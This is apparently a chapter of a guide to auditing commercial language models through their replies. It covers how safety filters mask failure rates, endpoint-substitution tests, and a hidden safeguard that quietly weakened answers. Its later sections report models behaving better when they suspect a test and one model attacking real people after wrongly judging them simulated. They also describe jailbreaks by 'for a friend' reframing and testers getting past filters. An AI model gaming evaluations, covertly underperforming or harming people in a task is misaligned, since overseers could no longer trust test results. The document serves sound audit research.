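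The scores a model computes in its last step can reveal its hidden dimension, d, which is a trade secret for most commercial models. In that step, the model multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but every list of scores is a combination of the same d basic patterns, so someone who collects enough lists can count the patterns and find d.

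The second reason for withholding log-probabilities is to make a model harder to copy. A competitor can train a model on another model's replies, a process called distillation. Text shows only which token the original model chose at each position. Log-probabilities also show how likely it was to choose other tokens, so each reply provides more information for training the copy.

Both concerns apply much less to an auditor than to the general public. To count the patterns in a model with a hidden dimension of 5,000, an attacker would need scores for more than 5,000 tokens on more than 5,000 prompts, or over 25 million numbers. The provider could offer the auditor a service that accepts a prompt and a reply and returns only the reply's total log-probability. The health group's 20,000 requests would then yield 20,000 numbers, which is far too few for this attack and of little use for distillation,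 but enough to score four pieces of bad advice for every question on the group's list.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that providers can give vetted evaluators deeper access without handing over the model. Evaluators would work through a controlled API, with temporary accounts, a log of their activity and a non-disclosure agreement. Providers would have to spend staff time setting this up and supervising it. Auditors would need the provider's permission, whereas anyone with an account can run a text-only test.

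A scoring service would also have to match the product, including the system prompt that the health assistant's answers depend on. That prompt belongs to the company that operates the assistant, while the log-probabilities come from the company that runs the model. If these are different companies, the group would need both to cooperate. Otherwise, it would get precise measurements of the model in a form that no patient uses.

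## What do safety filters hide from an auditor?

An auditor who reads only replies measures the model and its safety filters together. Suppose the health assistant's model recommends a double dose in answer to 10 percent of the test questions, and an output filter stops 99 percent of those replies. The failure rate that the group observes is

observed failure rate = model's failure rate × share of failures the filter misses

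which is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1 percent. A model that has no filter and fails on 0.1 percent of the questions gives the same figure. Either system would produce about 20 failures in 20,000 replies, and the count can't show which of the two the group is testing.

The difference matters if the filter stops working. The first system would then give about 2,000 failing replies in 20,000, while the second would still give 20. A filter can stop working on everything at once, as in an outage, or only on questions whose wording it doesn't recognise.

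The two systems look alike only if the replacements for blocked replies look ordinary. The first system's filter blocks about 9.9 percent of all replies. If the assistant replaces them with sound advice from a fallback model, nothing in the text seems unusual. If it shows an apology instead, it resembles a cautious unfiltered model that refuses one question in ten.

Counting the blocked replies would help a little. If the group could see that the filter had blocked 9.9 percent of replies and that another 0.1 percent had failed, it would know that the model's own failure rate on those questions was between 0.1 percent (if every block was a false alarm) and 10 percent (if every block prevented a failure). To narrow that range, the group would need to read the blocked replies.

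Filters also distort the search for failing prompts. If the judge sees only an apology, it gives a score of 0 and the search drops the prompt, even if the model had begun to write the worst answer of the audit. The search therefore favours prompts that get past the filter. An auditor can use the results to learn what users might be told today, but can learn little from them about what users would be told without the filter.

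### One model with and without its filters

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, so comparing them shows how much safety filters can hide from an auditor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test of exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4 percent of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answered when Fable 5's filters fired, did so in 8.8 percent.

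Anthropic did not report cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. The model's filters fired so consistently on cybersecurity tests that the company considered its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. An outsider who ran the Firefox test on Fable 5 would therefore expect a score of about 9 percent, although the model behind the filters could succeed ten times as often. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get past the filters on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, but they could not reliably get Fable 5 through long hacking tasks before its release.

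A fallback can also come late in a conversation. On ExploitBench, another hacking test, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of ordinary command-line work, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts triggered a filter, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 82.7 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score therefore comes from a mixture of two models, and the proportions would change with the filter's settings.

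Fable 5's cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the filter blocks it. An auditor can't practice attacks on this filter using an open model, because the probe depends on Claude's own activations.

### Four possible outcomes

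When a request touches a restricted subject, the deployed system can respond in four ways besides simply answering it.

| Outcome | What the API returns to the developer | What a user of the finished product sees |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled block: a filter stops the request or reply | A field marking a refusal, often with the policy area | Whatever message the operator has chosen |
| Refusal written by the model | Ordinary text | The same text |
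| Declared fallback: another model answers | An answer, with the name of the model that wrote it | An answer, with a notice if the operator adds one |
| Undeclared weakening: the system makes the answer worse | An answer | An answer |

An auditor who sees only text can tell a refusal from an answer, but usually can't tell which component refused or which model answered. An apology that recurs word for word across many questions suggests that it came from a filter, because a model's own refusals tend to vary. A long pause before the first word might mean that one model refused and a second took over, but a busy server also causes pauses.

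A developer who calls the API directly can tell more about where a refusal came from. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes a filter's block, which sets the stop reason to "refusal", from the model's own refusal, which arrives as standard text. It also lists an error code for requests that fail an input or copyright check. But according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, filter blocks and the model's own refusals both set the stop reason to "refusal", and the policy category identifies the filter. Since the two pages conflict, an auditor should save both the stop reason and the category, and should not assume that a refusal without a category came from a filter.

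Undeclared weakening is the hardest of the four to detect, because a poor answer can have many causes other than deliberate weakening. An auditor could write pairs of programming tasks that need the same work, one about an ordinary subject and one about a subject the provider might restrict. If the system solved 80 of 100 ordinary tasks and 60 of 100 sensitive ones, the difference would be about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. But the sensitive tasks might still be harder, and the auditor has to guess which subject to test.

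### What Anthropic's API reported in June 2026

In June 2026, a request that Fable 5's filters blocked came back as a normal response rather than an error. Anthropic documented these fields:

- **Stop reason:** the word "refusal".
- **Policy category:** hacking, biology, development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The field was empty if none of these applied.
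- **Explanation:** a sentence for people to read, with wording that could change.
- **Serving model:** the name of the model that produced the reply.
- **Attempts:** a list of every model that tried to answer, with the number of tokens each one wrote.

If a filter stopped Fable 5 partway through a reply and the product was not streaming its text, the API discarded the unfinished reply and had the fallback model start over. The list of attempts still included the discarded reply's token count, so an auditor could learn that Fable 5 had written 180 tokens before the filter stopped it, but could not see the text.

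Sticky routing keeps a conversation on the fallback model. The API marked the switch between models, but it did not mark later turns that went straight to the fallback model, because no model had declined them. An auditor who looked only for these marks would attribute Opus 4.8's answers on those turns to Fable 5. Saving the name of the model that wrote each reply avoids this error. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, can record the refusal details automatically.

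The API response had no field for a filter's score or its threshold. If a filter blocked everything above 0.8, requests scoring 0.79 and 0.02 would both go through with nothing in the response to distinguish them. The API also did not report when the probe had flagged a request that the second stage then cleared. The health group could count blocks from these fields, but it could not work out how many failures the filters had missed or how many harmless questions they had stopped.

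Anthropic now lists a fifth category for other harms, and the handover mark now includes the category that triggered the handover. Developers can also let Anthropic choose the fallback model, but Anthropic does not publish its routing rules for each model. It still does not provide scores or thresholds.

Anthropic now charges for blocked requests in three categories, including biology, even when the model has written nothing, to discourage people from probing the filters at scale. It chose the categories in which it measured few false alarms as of September 2026. A developer can infer that Anthropic considers its biology filter fairly precise, but Anthropic's page gives no error rate.

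### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI added scores to its API on June 4, 2026, according to its changelog. Developers can request them with any reply, and the API rates both the prompt and the reply from 0 to 1 in 13 categories. These scores initially appear to be the information missing from Anthropic's responses.

However, the scores come from a general moderation model and don't affect how the main model answers. OpenAI tells developers to treat them as signals for their own policies. An auditor could already get similar scores by sending the text of a prompt or reply to the same moderation model, which is free to use. The categories include violence, hate and self-harm, but none covers mistaken medical advice, so a reply that wrongly told a patient to take two tablets might well score close to zero. OpenAI also plans to keep updating the moderation model, so a score of 0.4 may not mean the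 same thing a few months later.

OpenAI enforces its own rules through other checks, which return much less information. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system, introduced with GPT-5, that sorts requests by risk without giving developers the cutoffs. OpenAI may hold back a streamed reply while it runs further checks, and if the reply fails them, the user sees none of it. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, such a delay does not mean the user has broken a rule.

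On June 23, OpenAI released a safety dashboard that shows account holders which requests OpenAI has blocked, grouped by the identifier that the developer assigns to each end user. The company that runs the health assistant holds the account, so the auditing group would have to ask that company for the figures. The figures wouldn't show what the checks let through.

OpenAI has also added alerts that developers can look up by request. Its *Retrieve a safety alert* lists an error type, a generic reason and a field showing whether OpenAI paused the request. The named error types concern agents that might move, read or destroy data without permission, so they would help little with a question about tablets. Even an alert marked "paused" does not confirm that the system stopped writing its response.

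### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard designed to be invisible to users. It made the system give worse answers than it could when someone asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing chips. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

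According to the passage, the system could change the user's prompt before the model read it, use activation steering, or apply a small set of extra trained weights. Fable 5 would still write the answer, so an auditor could not detect the safeguard from the serving model's name. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. At that rate, 20,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic would include about six weakened answers, none of them labelled.

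Anthropic gave several reasons for limiting this kind of help. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would also restrict people willing to ignore the terms. The company later cited national security. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the safeguards were there to stop Claude from eroding the American lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them.

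Anthropic hid the safeguard so that it could release Fable 5 quickly and disturb few legitimate users, according to a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it would have needed longer to make one robust. It also said that it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly.

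Researchers objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several of their arguments. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the claim that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its power without slowing the frontier.

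According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that secretly weakening the model would prevent academics from benchmarking it. A researcher who got a low score on a restricted subject could not have known whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguard had suppressed it.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defended Anthropic's right to withhold help from competitors but called it a serious mistake to do so secretly. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusal altogether.

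Anthropic reversed the decision on June 10, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. It still limits help with frontier model development.

The critics were right about the secrecy, at least for testing. A hidden safeguard casts doubt on every poor answer in the same field, while a visible block only deprives an auditor of one answer. The episode is also poor evidence that outsiders would catch such a safeguard, since the critics Goldman quotes were reacting to Anthropic's own disclosure. If the system card had left out that disclosure, an auditor would have needed both the right matched tasks and a reason to try them to suspect anything.

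### What filter logs would show

A provider's filter logs could answer most of the questions that the text leaves open. A useful log would contain the following for every request:

- the time, the request's ID and the versions of the model and filters
- each filter's score and the threshold in force
- the decision, including decisions to let the request through
- any text the filter blocked
- the name of the model that answered
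- any later review, warning or suspension

With such a log for its own 20,000 requests, the group could calculate the filter's miss rate. In the example that opened this section, it would find 1,980 blocked double-dose replies alongside the 20 it had already seen. The miss rate would be 20 out of 2,000, or 1 percent, and the group would know it was testing a dangerous model behind a good filter. With an input filter, the log would contain fewer replies to count, because the model never answers the questions that the filter blocks. The provider would have to run those questions again with the filter off.

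Scores would also make it easier to find failures in real use. Suppose the assistant answers a million missed-dose questions, the filter passes 990,000 of the replies, and 100 of those recommend a double dose. If the group read 5,000 of the passed replies at random, it would have about a 40 percent chance of finding a failure. Now suppose that 80 of the 100 failures are among the 10,000 passed replies with the highest scores. If the group read 2,500 of those at random, it would find about 20 failures. It could then read 2,500 of the remaining 980,000 replies, but finding no failures there would rule out only failure rates above about 0.12 percent. The total number of failures would therefore remain uncertain.

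Logs of real traffic would also show what share of requests the filters check. In the opening example, if the filter failed to run on 1 percent of requests, the overall failure rate would almost double, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Such gaps are plausible, since OpenAI's moderation check sometimes returns an error instead of a score, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, the company's coding product. An auditor who tests one product may therefore learn little about the filters in another.

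An auditor could also use a log to see when a filter's boundary changed. Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked almost all biology questions, and at one point even "What is protein?" triggered a fallback. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent, and that users should see far fewer of them on everyday health questions.

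That update could have changed the results of a health audit without any change to the underlying models. Suppose the assistant ran on Fable 5 with fallback switched on, and 40 percent of missed-dose questions triggered the filter in June. If fallbacks on those questions also fell by 85 percent, only 6 percent of the questions would have triggered the filter after the update, and Fable 5 would have answered 94 percent of them instead of 60 percent. A failure rate measured in June would then no longer have described the product.

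Anthropic announced this change, but a provider could make a smaller adjustment without telling anyone. An auditor with saved scores could calculate which past requests a new threshold would have blocked, without resending them. This works only while the filter stays the same, because a retrained filter would give the same requests different scores.

Logs could also record what a provider did after sending a reply. OpenAI may suspend access to its cybersecurity models once a customer's suspicious traffic passes an undisclosed threshold, so a reply that looks like a failure in an audit may have counted towards a suspension. Such follow-up can stop an attacker who needs hundreds of replies, but it does much less for a patient who has already followed dangerous dosing advice.

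The main argument against returning all this with every reply is that detailed block signals help attackers learn to get past a filter. An auditor doesn't need the information during the test, so the provider could hand over the records for the group's own requests privately some weeks later. The group wrote the questions itself, so no patient's privacy would be at stake, and the group could check the log against its saved replies for missing or contradictory entries.

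The records would still be sensitive because they would reveal the filters' thresholds. Charnock and colleagues place thresholds and filter performance figures in the middle of three levels of disclosure, and direct access to the filters in the highest. They recommend controlling access to this material in the same way as deeper access to the model.

Logs of real traffic are harder to share because they contain patients' questions. A provider could release only counts, broken down by date, language and decision, but then outsiders couldn't check whether the decisions were right. Some records may also be incomplete. OpenAI's safety alerts, for example, leave out the reason when a customer has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data.

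Unless the law gives auditors a right to these logs, the provider decides whether to share them. The health group could still get some of the same information from the company that runs the assistant. If the assistant uses Anthropic's API, that company already receives the stop reason, policy category and serving model for each request, and could share those fields for the group's 20,000 questions without waiting for Anthropic.

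## Is the model that was tested the one the public uses?

An audit measures the system that answered the auditor's requests on the days of the test, and the public may get a different one. The provider may have updated the model since then, the company's app may add instructions that the API doesn't, or a reseller may be running a cheaper model under the same name. The group testing the health assistant could easily run into this problem, because sending 20,000 questions through an API is much quicker than typing them into an app. A failure rate measured through the API may not hold for the app.

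### How one name can cover several systems

The version behind a model name can change. OpenAI's chat-latest points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's changelog lists new versions under that name on May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. An audit of chat-latest from mid-May to mid-August would have mixed replies from four versions. OpenAI recommends other models for production software. A fixed version makes results easier to repeat, but chat-latest is closer to what ChatGPT users get, so an auditor concerned with those users may have to test chat-latest quickly, before the version changes.

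A model can also change while its name stays the same. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images without changing the model's name. Providers can also introduce faults by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's replies worse in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, they would have affected about 3,200 of the health group's 20,000 replies.

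The same model can behave differently in an app and through an API because the system prompts differ. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor testing Grok through the API at the time would probably have seen nothing unusual.

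Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model. To save money, a seller may quantize the model, which means storing its weights less precisely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. This can change the replies. A reseller of closed models can also send requests to a cheaper model instead. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared 28 endpoints (each is one provider's service for one model) on six reseller platforms with the official versions. Seven were inconsistent with the models they advertised, most of which were expensive proprietary models.

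### Comparing two endpoints by their replies

Asking a model for its name is a poor check, because two sizes or versions of a model may give the same answer. A better approach is to collect many replies from both endpoints and test whether they could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind that needs only text:

1. Choose 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue short passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
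2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from endpoint A and ten from endpoint B, all at a temperature of 1 and no longer than 50 tokens. This gives 250 replies from each.
3. Take every pair of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Average these counts for pairs within A, for pairs within B, and for pairs with one reply from each.
5. Combine the averages into a single distance, D.
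6. Pool the replies, deal them at random into two new groups, and calculate D again. Repeat this many times to see how large D gets by chance.

The distance is

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

where S is the average number of matching positions. Suppose two replies from A match at 20 positions on average, two from B at 22, and one from each at 18. Then D is 20 + 22 − 36, or 6. If the endpoints served the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. If only one shuffle in 100 produces a D of 6 or more, the auditor has good evidence that the endpoints differ. (In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues drew extra replies from the reference model instead of shuffling, but shuffling gave the same trends.)

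The test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4 percent, so in a typical comparison it missed the change almost a quarter of the time. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It easily detected a swap to an unrelated model but had more trouble telling apart versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, with a power of about 75 percent for some pairs.

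Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. Eleven failed, including every one run by Perplexity, and each audit cost less than $1. Together.ai passed every test even though it was one of only two providers that disclosed an optimisation likely to change the replies. Its compression may have had little effect, or the test may not have been sensitive enough to find it. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

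Failing the test doesn't mean that an endpoint is less safe. On a set of programming problems, endpoints that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the distance explained only about 39 percent of the variation. The test also can't distinguish a different model from a different system prompt. If the health group compared the assistant's app with the bare model behind it, the group would probably find a difference. To learn whether the app gives worse dosing advice, it would still have to send questions from its list through the app.

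### Using a trusted local copy

An auditor who has the genuine model can run it as often as necessary and send far fewer requests to the suspect API. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary user questions to the API, once each, and collect 100 replies to each question from a local copy of the model.

The local copy also scores all the replies. For each token in a reply, it ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least likely and records that token's rank. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a reply with many unlikely tokens scores high. The auditor finds the position of the API's reply among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its position is 0.73.

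If both models are the same, the 100 positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API serves a compressed model that produces slightly odder words, too many positions will fall near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard check for whether numbers follow an expected distribution, measures how far the positions are from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly sends some share of requests to another model. The table gives the detection rate averaged over every share from 0 to 100 percent, with both tests limited to 100 API replies.

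| Hidden change | Rank-based test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B compressed to 4 bits | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B compressed to 4 bits | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B compressed to 4 bits | 39% | 21% |
| The same three models compressed to 8 bits | 5–13% | 4–16% |
| A hidden system prompt that encourages harmful replies | 86–90% | 75–82% |

Since both tests allow a 5 percent false alarm rate, most of the 8-bit results are little better than chance. Hidden system prompts were much easier to detect, which is encouraging for safety audits because such a prompt can do far more harm than mild compression.

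The rank-based test also avoided a false alarm on a Mistral endpoint, which Gao and colleagues' test flagged every time because the API left out the space at the start of each reply. The missing space shifted every later character by one position, so characters that should have matched did not. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21 percent.

An outsider can't run this test on Claude or GPT-6 because nobody outside the companies has a local copy. Fang and colleagues instead use the official API as the reference. They ask for obscure numerical facts that the official model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. In a trial with four models, the official one repeated its recorded answers 84 to 93 percent of the time, while the others gave those answers 44 to 79 percent of the time. Across 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155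 substitutions that might have saved a reseller money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Checking a reseller's GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the auditor has prepared the questions.

This method deliberately ignores differences in system prompts and settings. A pass suggests that two services use the same model, but they could still give patients different advice.

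### When replies aren't enough

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results from Gao and colleagues' test. When a smaller model was compressed, the test detected the change less than 20 percent of the time, and usually close to 5 percent, about what chance would produce. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because companies run models on different software. A text-only test can therefore miss a real substitution or wrongly flag an honest provider, so an auditor should try it on known cases before relying on it.

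Sending only some requests to a substitute makes detection harder still. If a share q of replies comes from the substitute, the expected distance from the genuine model is

D(q) = q² × D(1)

where D(1) is the distance when every reply comes from the substitute. With one request in ten going to a cheaper model, the distance is only 1 percent as large. Fang and colleagues' method copes better with this, and in simulations it caught 95 percent of cases in which the reseller diverted 15 percent of requests.

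A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send those to the genuine model. Strange or repeated questions are easiest to spot, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues use real user questions and ask each only once.

### The cost of watching for changes

Auditors can check whether a system changed during an audit by comparing an endpoint's replies with its earlier ones. This takes very little money if the endpoint returns log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in return, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They do this ten times on each of two dates, average the values for each token, and measure how far the averages have moved. They then shuffle the results, as in Gao and colleagues' test, to check whether the shift is larger than the usual noise.

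In a newer paper, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get close to this performance with text alone by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely start of the answer. At a temperature of 0, tiny rounding differences decide which one the model picks, so the answer varies. A slight change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then picks the same token every time. To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps any that get more than one answer. Each later check needs only five prompts, sent three times each.

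Both papers estimate the cost of checking one endpoint every hour for a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The last column gives the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What the API must allow | Yearly cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
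| Border inputs | Temperature of 0 | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Gao and colleagues' test, adapted | Temperature of 0 | $67 | 0.88 |
| Gao and colleagues' test, original | Text only | $146 | 0.67 |

The first and last rows come from the earlier paper. The middle two come from the later one, which used more models, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The differences in cost are too large to be explained by this.

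Both methods also found changes in deployed models. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over about four months, but none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Border inputs flagged 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

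Neither method is much use on the strongest closed models. GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer log-probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned them. Border inputs require a temperature of 0 and a visible first token, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 allow neither. The health group would have to compare whole replies instead. It could send 25 fixed questions ten times each at the start, middle and end of its audit, for 750 replies in total. That should reveal a switch to an unrelated model, but it could easily miss a small update.

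A detected change may not affect safety. Log-probability tracking can pick up a single step of training on one example, which may have no effect on dosing advice. Detecting a change is a reason to repeat part of the audit, starting with the prompts that failed before.

### Special treatment for auditors

All these checks depend on the provider treating the auditor like any other customer. Fang and colleagues note that a dishonest reseller could use the user's account, among other things, to decide which model answers. A provider may also have a legitimate reason to treat accounts differently. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, gives approved security researchers models trained for work such as penetration testing. An auditor with that kind of access could end up testing a system the public can't use.

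The health group could check for special treatment by sending half its questions from an account in its own name and half from ordinary accounts that volunteers already use. Suppose the group's account gets 5 failures in 10,000 replies and the volunteers' accounts get 20 in another 10,000. If the system treated everyone alike, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about one audit in 250. If neither half produces any failures, the comparison provides almost no information about rare ones. The volunteers' app settings and past conversations could also affect the replies, so new accounts would make the comparison cleaner.

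### Models that suspect a test

Even if the provider treats everyone alike, the model may respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost none to nearly the American level within months.

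The 96 percent figure shows that the possibility of a test came up almost every time, which makes good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. It doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested, or that it behaved better as a result. It also doesn't show how often the possibility comes up in ordinary use. If it comes up just as often with real users, the model's behaviour in tests might still be a fair guide. The figure also comes from alignment evaluations, and a plain question about a forgotten tablet may raise much less suspicion.

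In 43 percent of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. But the company gives little or no indication of how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

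To measure the effect, a tester has to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well.

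The health group could run a better-controlled version using text alone. It would take a question that often draws bad advice and send it 200 times unchanged, 200 times with a sentence describing it as part of a safety test, and 200 times with a sentence asking the assistant to be careful. If the test sentence reduced failures much more than the request for care, the group would have evidence that the assistant behaves better when a prompt mentions a test. The group still wouldn't know how often the assistant treats a question as a test when the prompt doesn't mention one.

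When a model suspects that it is being tested, a clean result loses more of its value as evidence than a failure does. During a security evaluation at the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes the situation isn't real. The same applies to the health assistant, since dangerous advice can harm a patient even if the model mistook the question for a test.

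### What to record

A reader can tie a result to a particular system only if the auditor saved the details during the test, because many of them are impossible to recover later. The health group should keep:

- the product and the route to it, such as the web app, the company's API or a reseller, with the app's version number
- the model name it requested and the name that came back with each reply, which can also reveal a declared fallback
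- every setting it chose, including the reasoning effort, and a note of those it couldn't see or change
- the type of account, the country and the language
- the time of every request, with its ID if the API provides one
- the full text of every prompt and reply, including earlier turns and any system prompt the group wrote
- the results of its checks for changes during the audit, and the size of change those checks could have detected

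The group could then report that it sent 5,000 questions, drawn at random from its published list, to the assistant's web app from new free accounts in Britain between November 9 and 13, 2026. If no reply recommended a double dose and the judge missed nothing, it could add with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate for that list on that app that week was below 0.06 percent.

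## What have text-only audits found, and what have they missed?

Outside auditors have found serious failures in widely used products with as few as 60 prepared questions. It is harder to tell what they missed, because nobody has a complete list of a commercial system's faults. So researchers have also planted faults in models and tested whether auditors could find them. Auditors did badly on some of these models, even with more access than the public gets.

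### ChatGPT and three simulated teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT would give dangerous advice to children. The group, which campaigns for regulation of online platforms, opened free accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one interested in self-harm, one in extreme dieting and one in drugs and alcohol. Researchers prepared 20 questions for each and allowed up to two hours per conversation. Two of the three accounts received harmful advice within two minutes of registration, and the third within 20 minutes.

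These conversations were a search, in the sense used earlier. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers said the question was for a friend or a presentation, which usually got an answer. They also accepted its offers of further help when they thought these might lead to something harmful. The recordings therefore show that ChatGPT could give a child harmful answers, but not how often it did.

To measure how often the model gave harmful replies, the researchers sent each of the 60 questions to OpenAI's API 20 times. They used chatgpt-4o-latest, the closest available match to the model in the app, at a temperature of 1. They read all 1,200 replies and marked as harmful any that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They labelled 638 replies, or 53 percent, as harmful.

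One heading in the report misstates this as harmful responses to "53% of prompts". By the group's own count, 36 of the 60 questions (60 percent) drew at least one harmful reply. On average, 89 percent of the 720 replies to those 36 questions were harmful, while the other 24 questions drew no harmful replies in 20 attempts each. With failures this clustered, the correlation between replies to the same question must have been at least 0.75, so the 1,200 replies carried no more information about the overall rate than about 80 independent ones. Asking 600 questions twice each would have given a much better estimate for the same money.

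Even a precise estimate would have applied only to questions like these. The researchers wrote them to reflect the interests of vulnerable teenagers, and they range from asking for suicide methods to asking whether steroids make people taller. Only one question states the user's age, although several mention school or parents, and an API request doesn't include the birth date that a ChatGPT account does, so the 53 percent is closer to a failure rate for anonymous users than for children. The organisation that wrote the questions also labelled the responses, and it campaigns on the issue, so labels from outsiders would have made the figure more convincing.

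The app did worse than the API, giving harmful answers to 45 of the 60 questions even though the API had 20 chances to fail on each. The researchers suspect that the app's system prompt made the model more compliant. The app conversations also differed in that the model could see earlier messages and the researchers pushed back against refusals. Whatever the cause, an auditor who tested only the API would have underestimated the problem in the app.

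O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, that OpenAI did not directly address the study's findings but said it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations. The news agency reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave warnings and often mentioned crisis hotlines, but then provided detailed plans.

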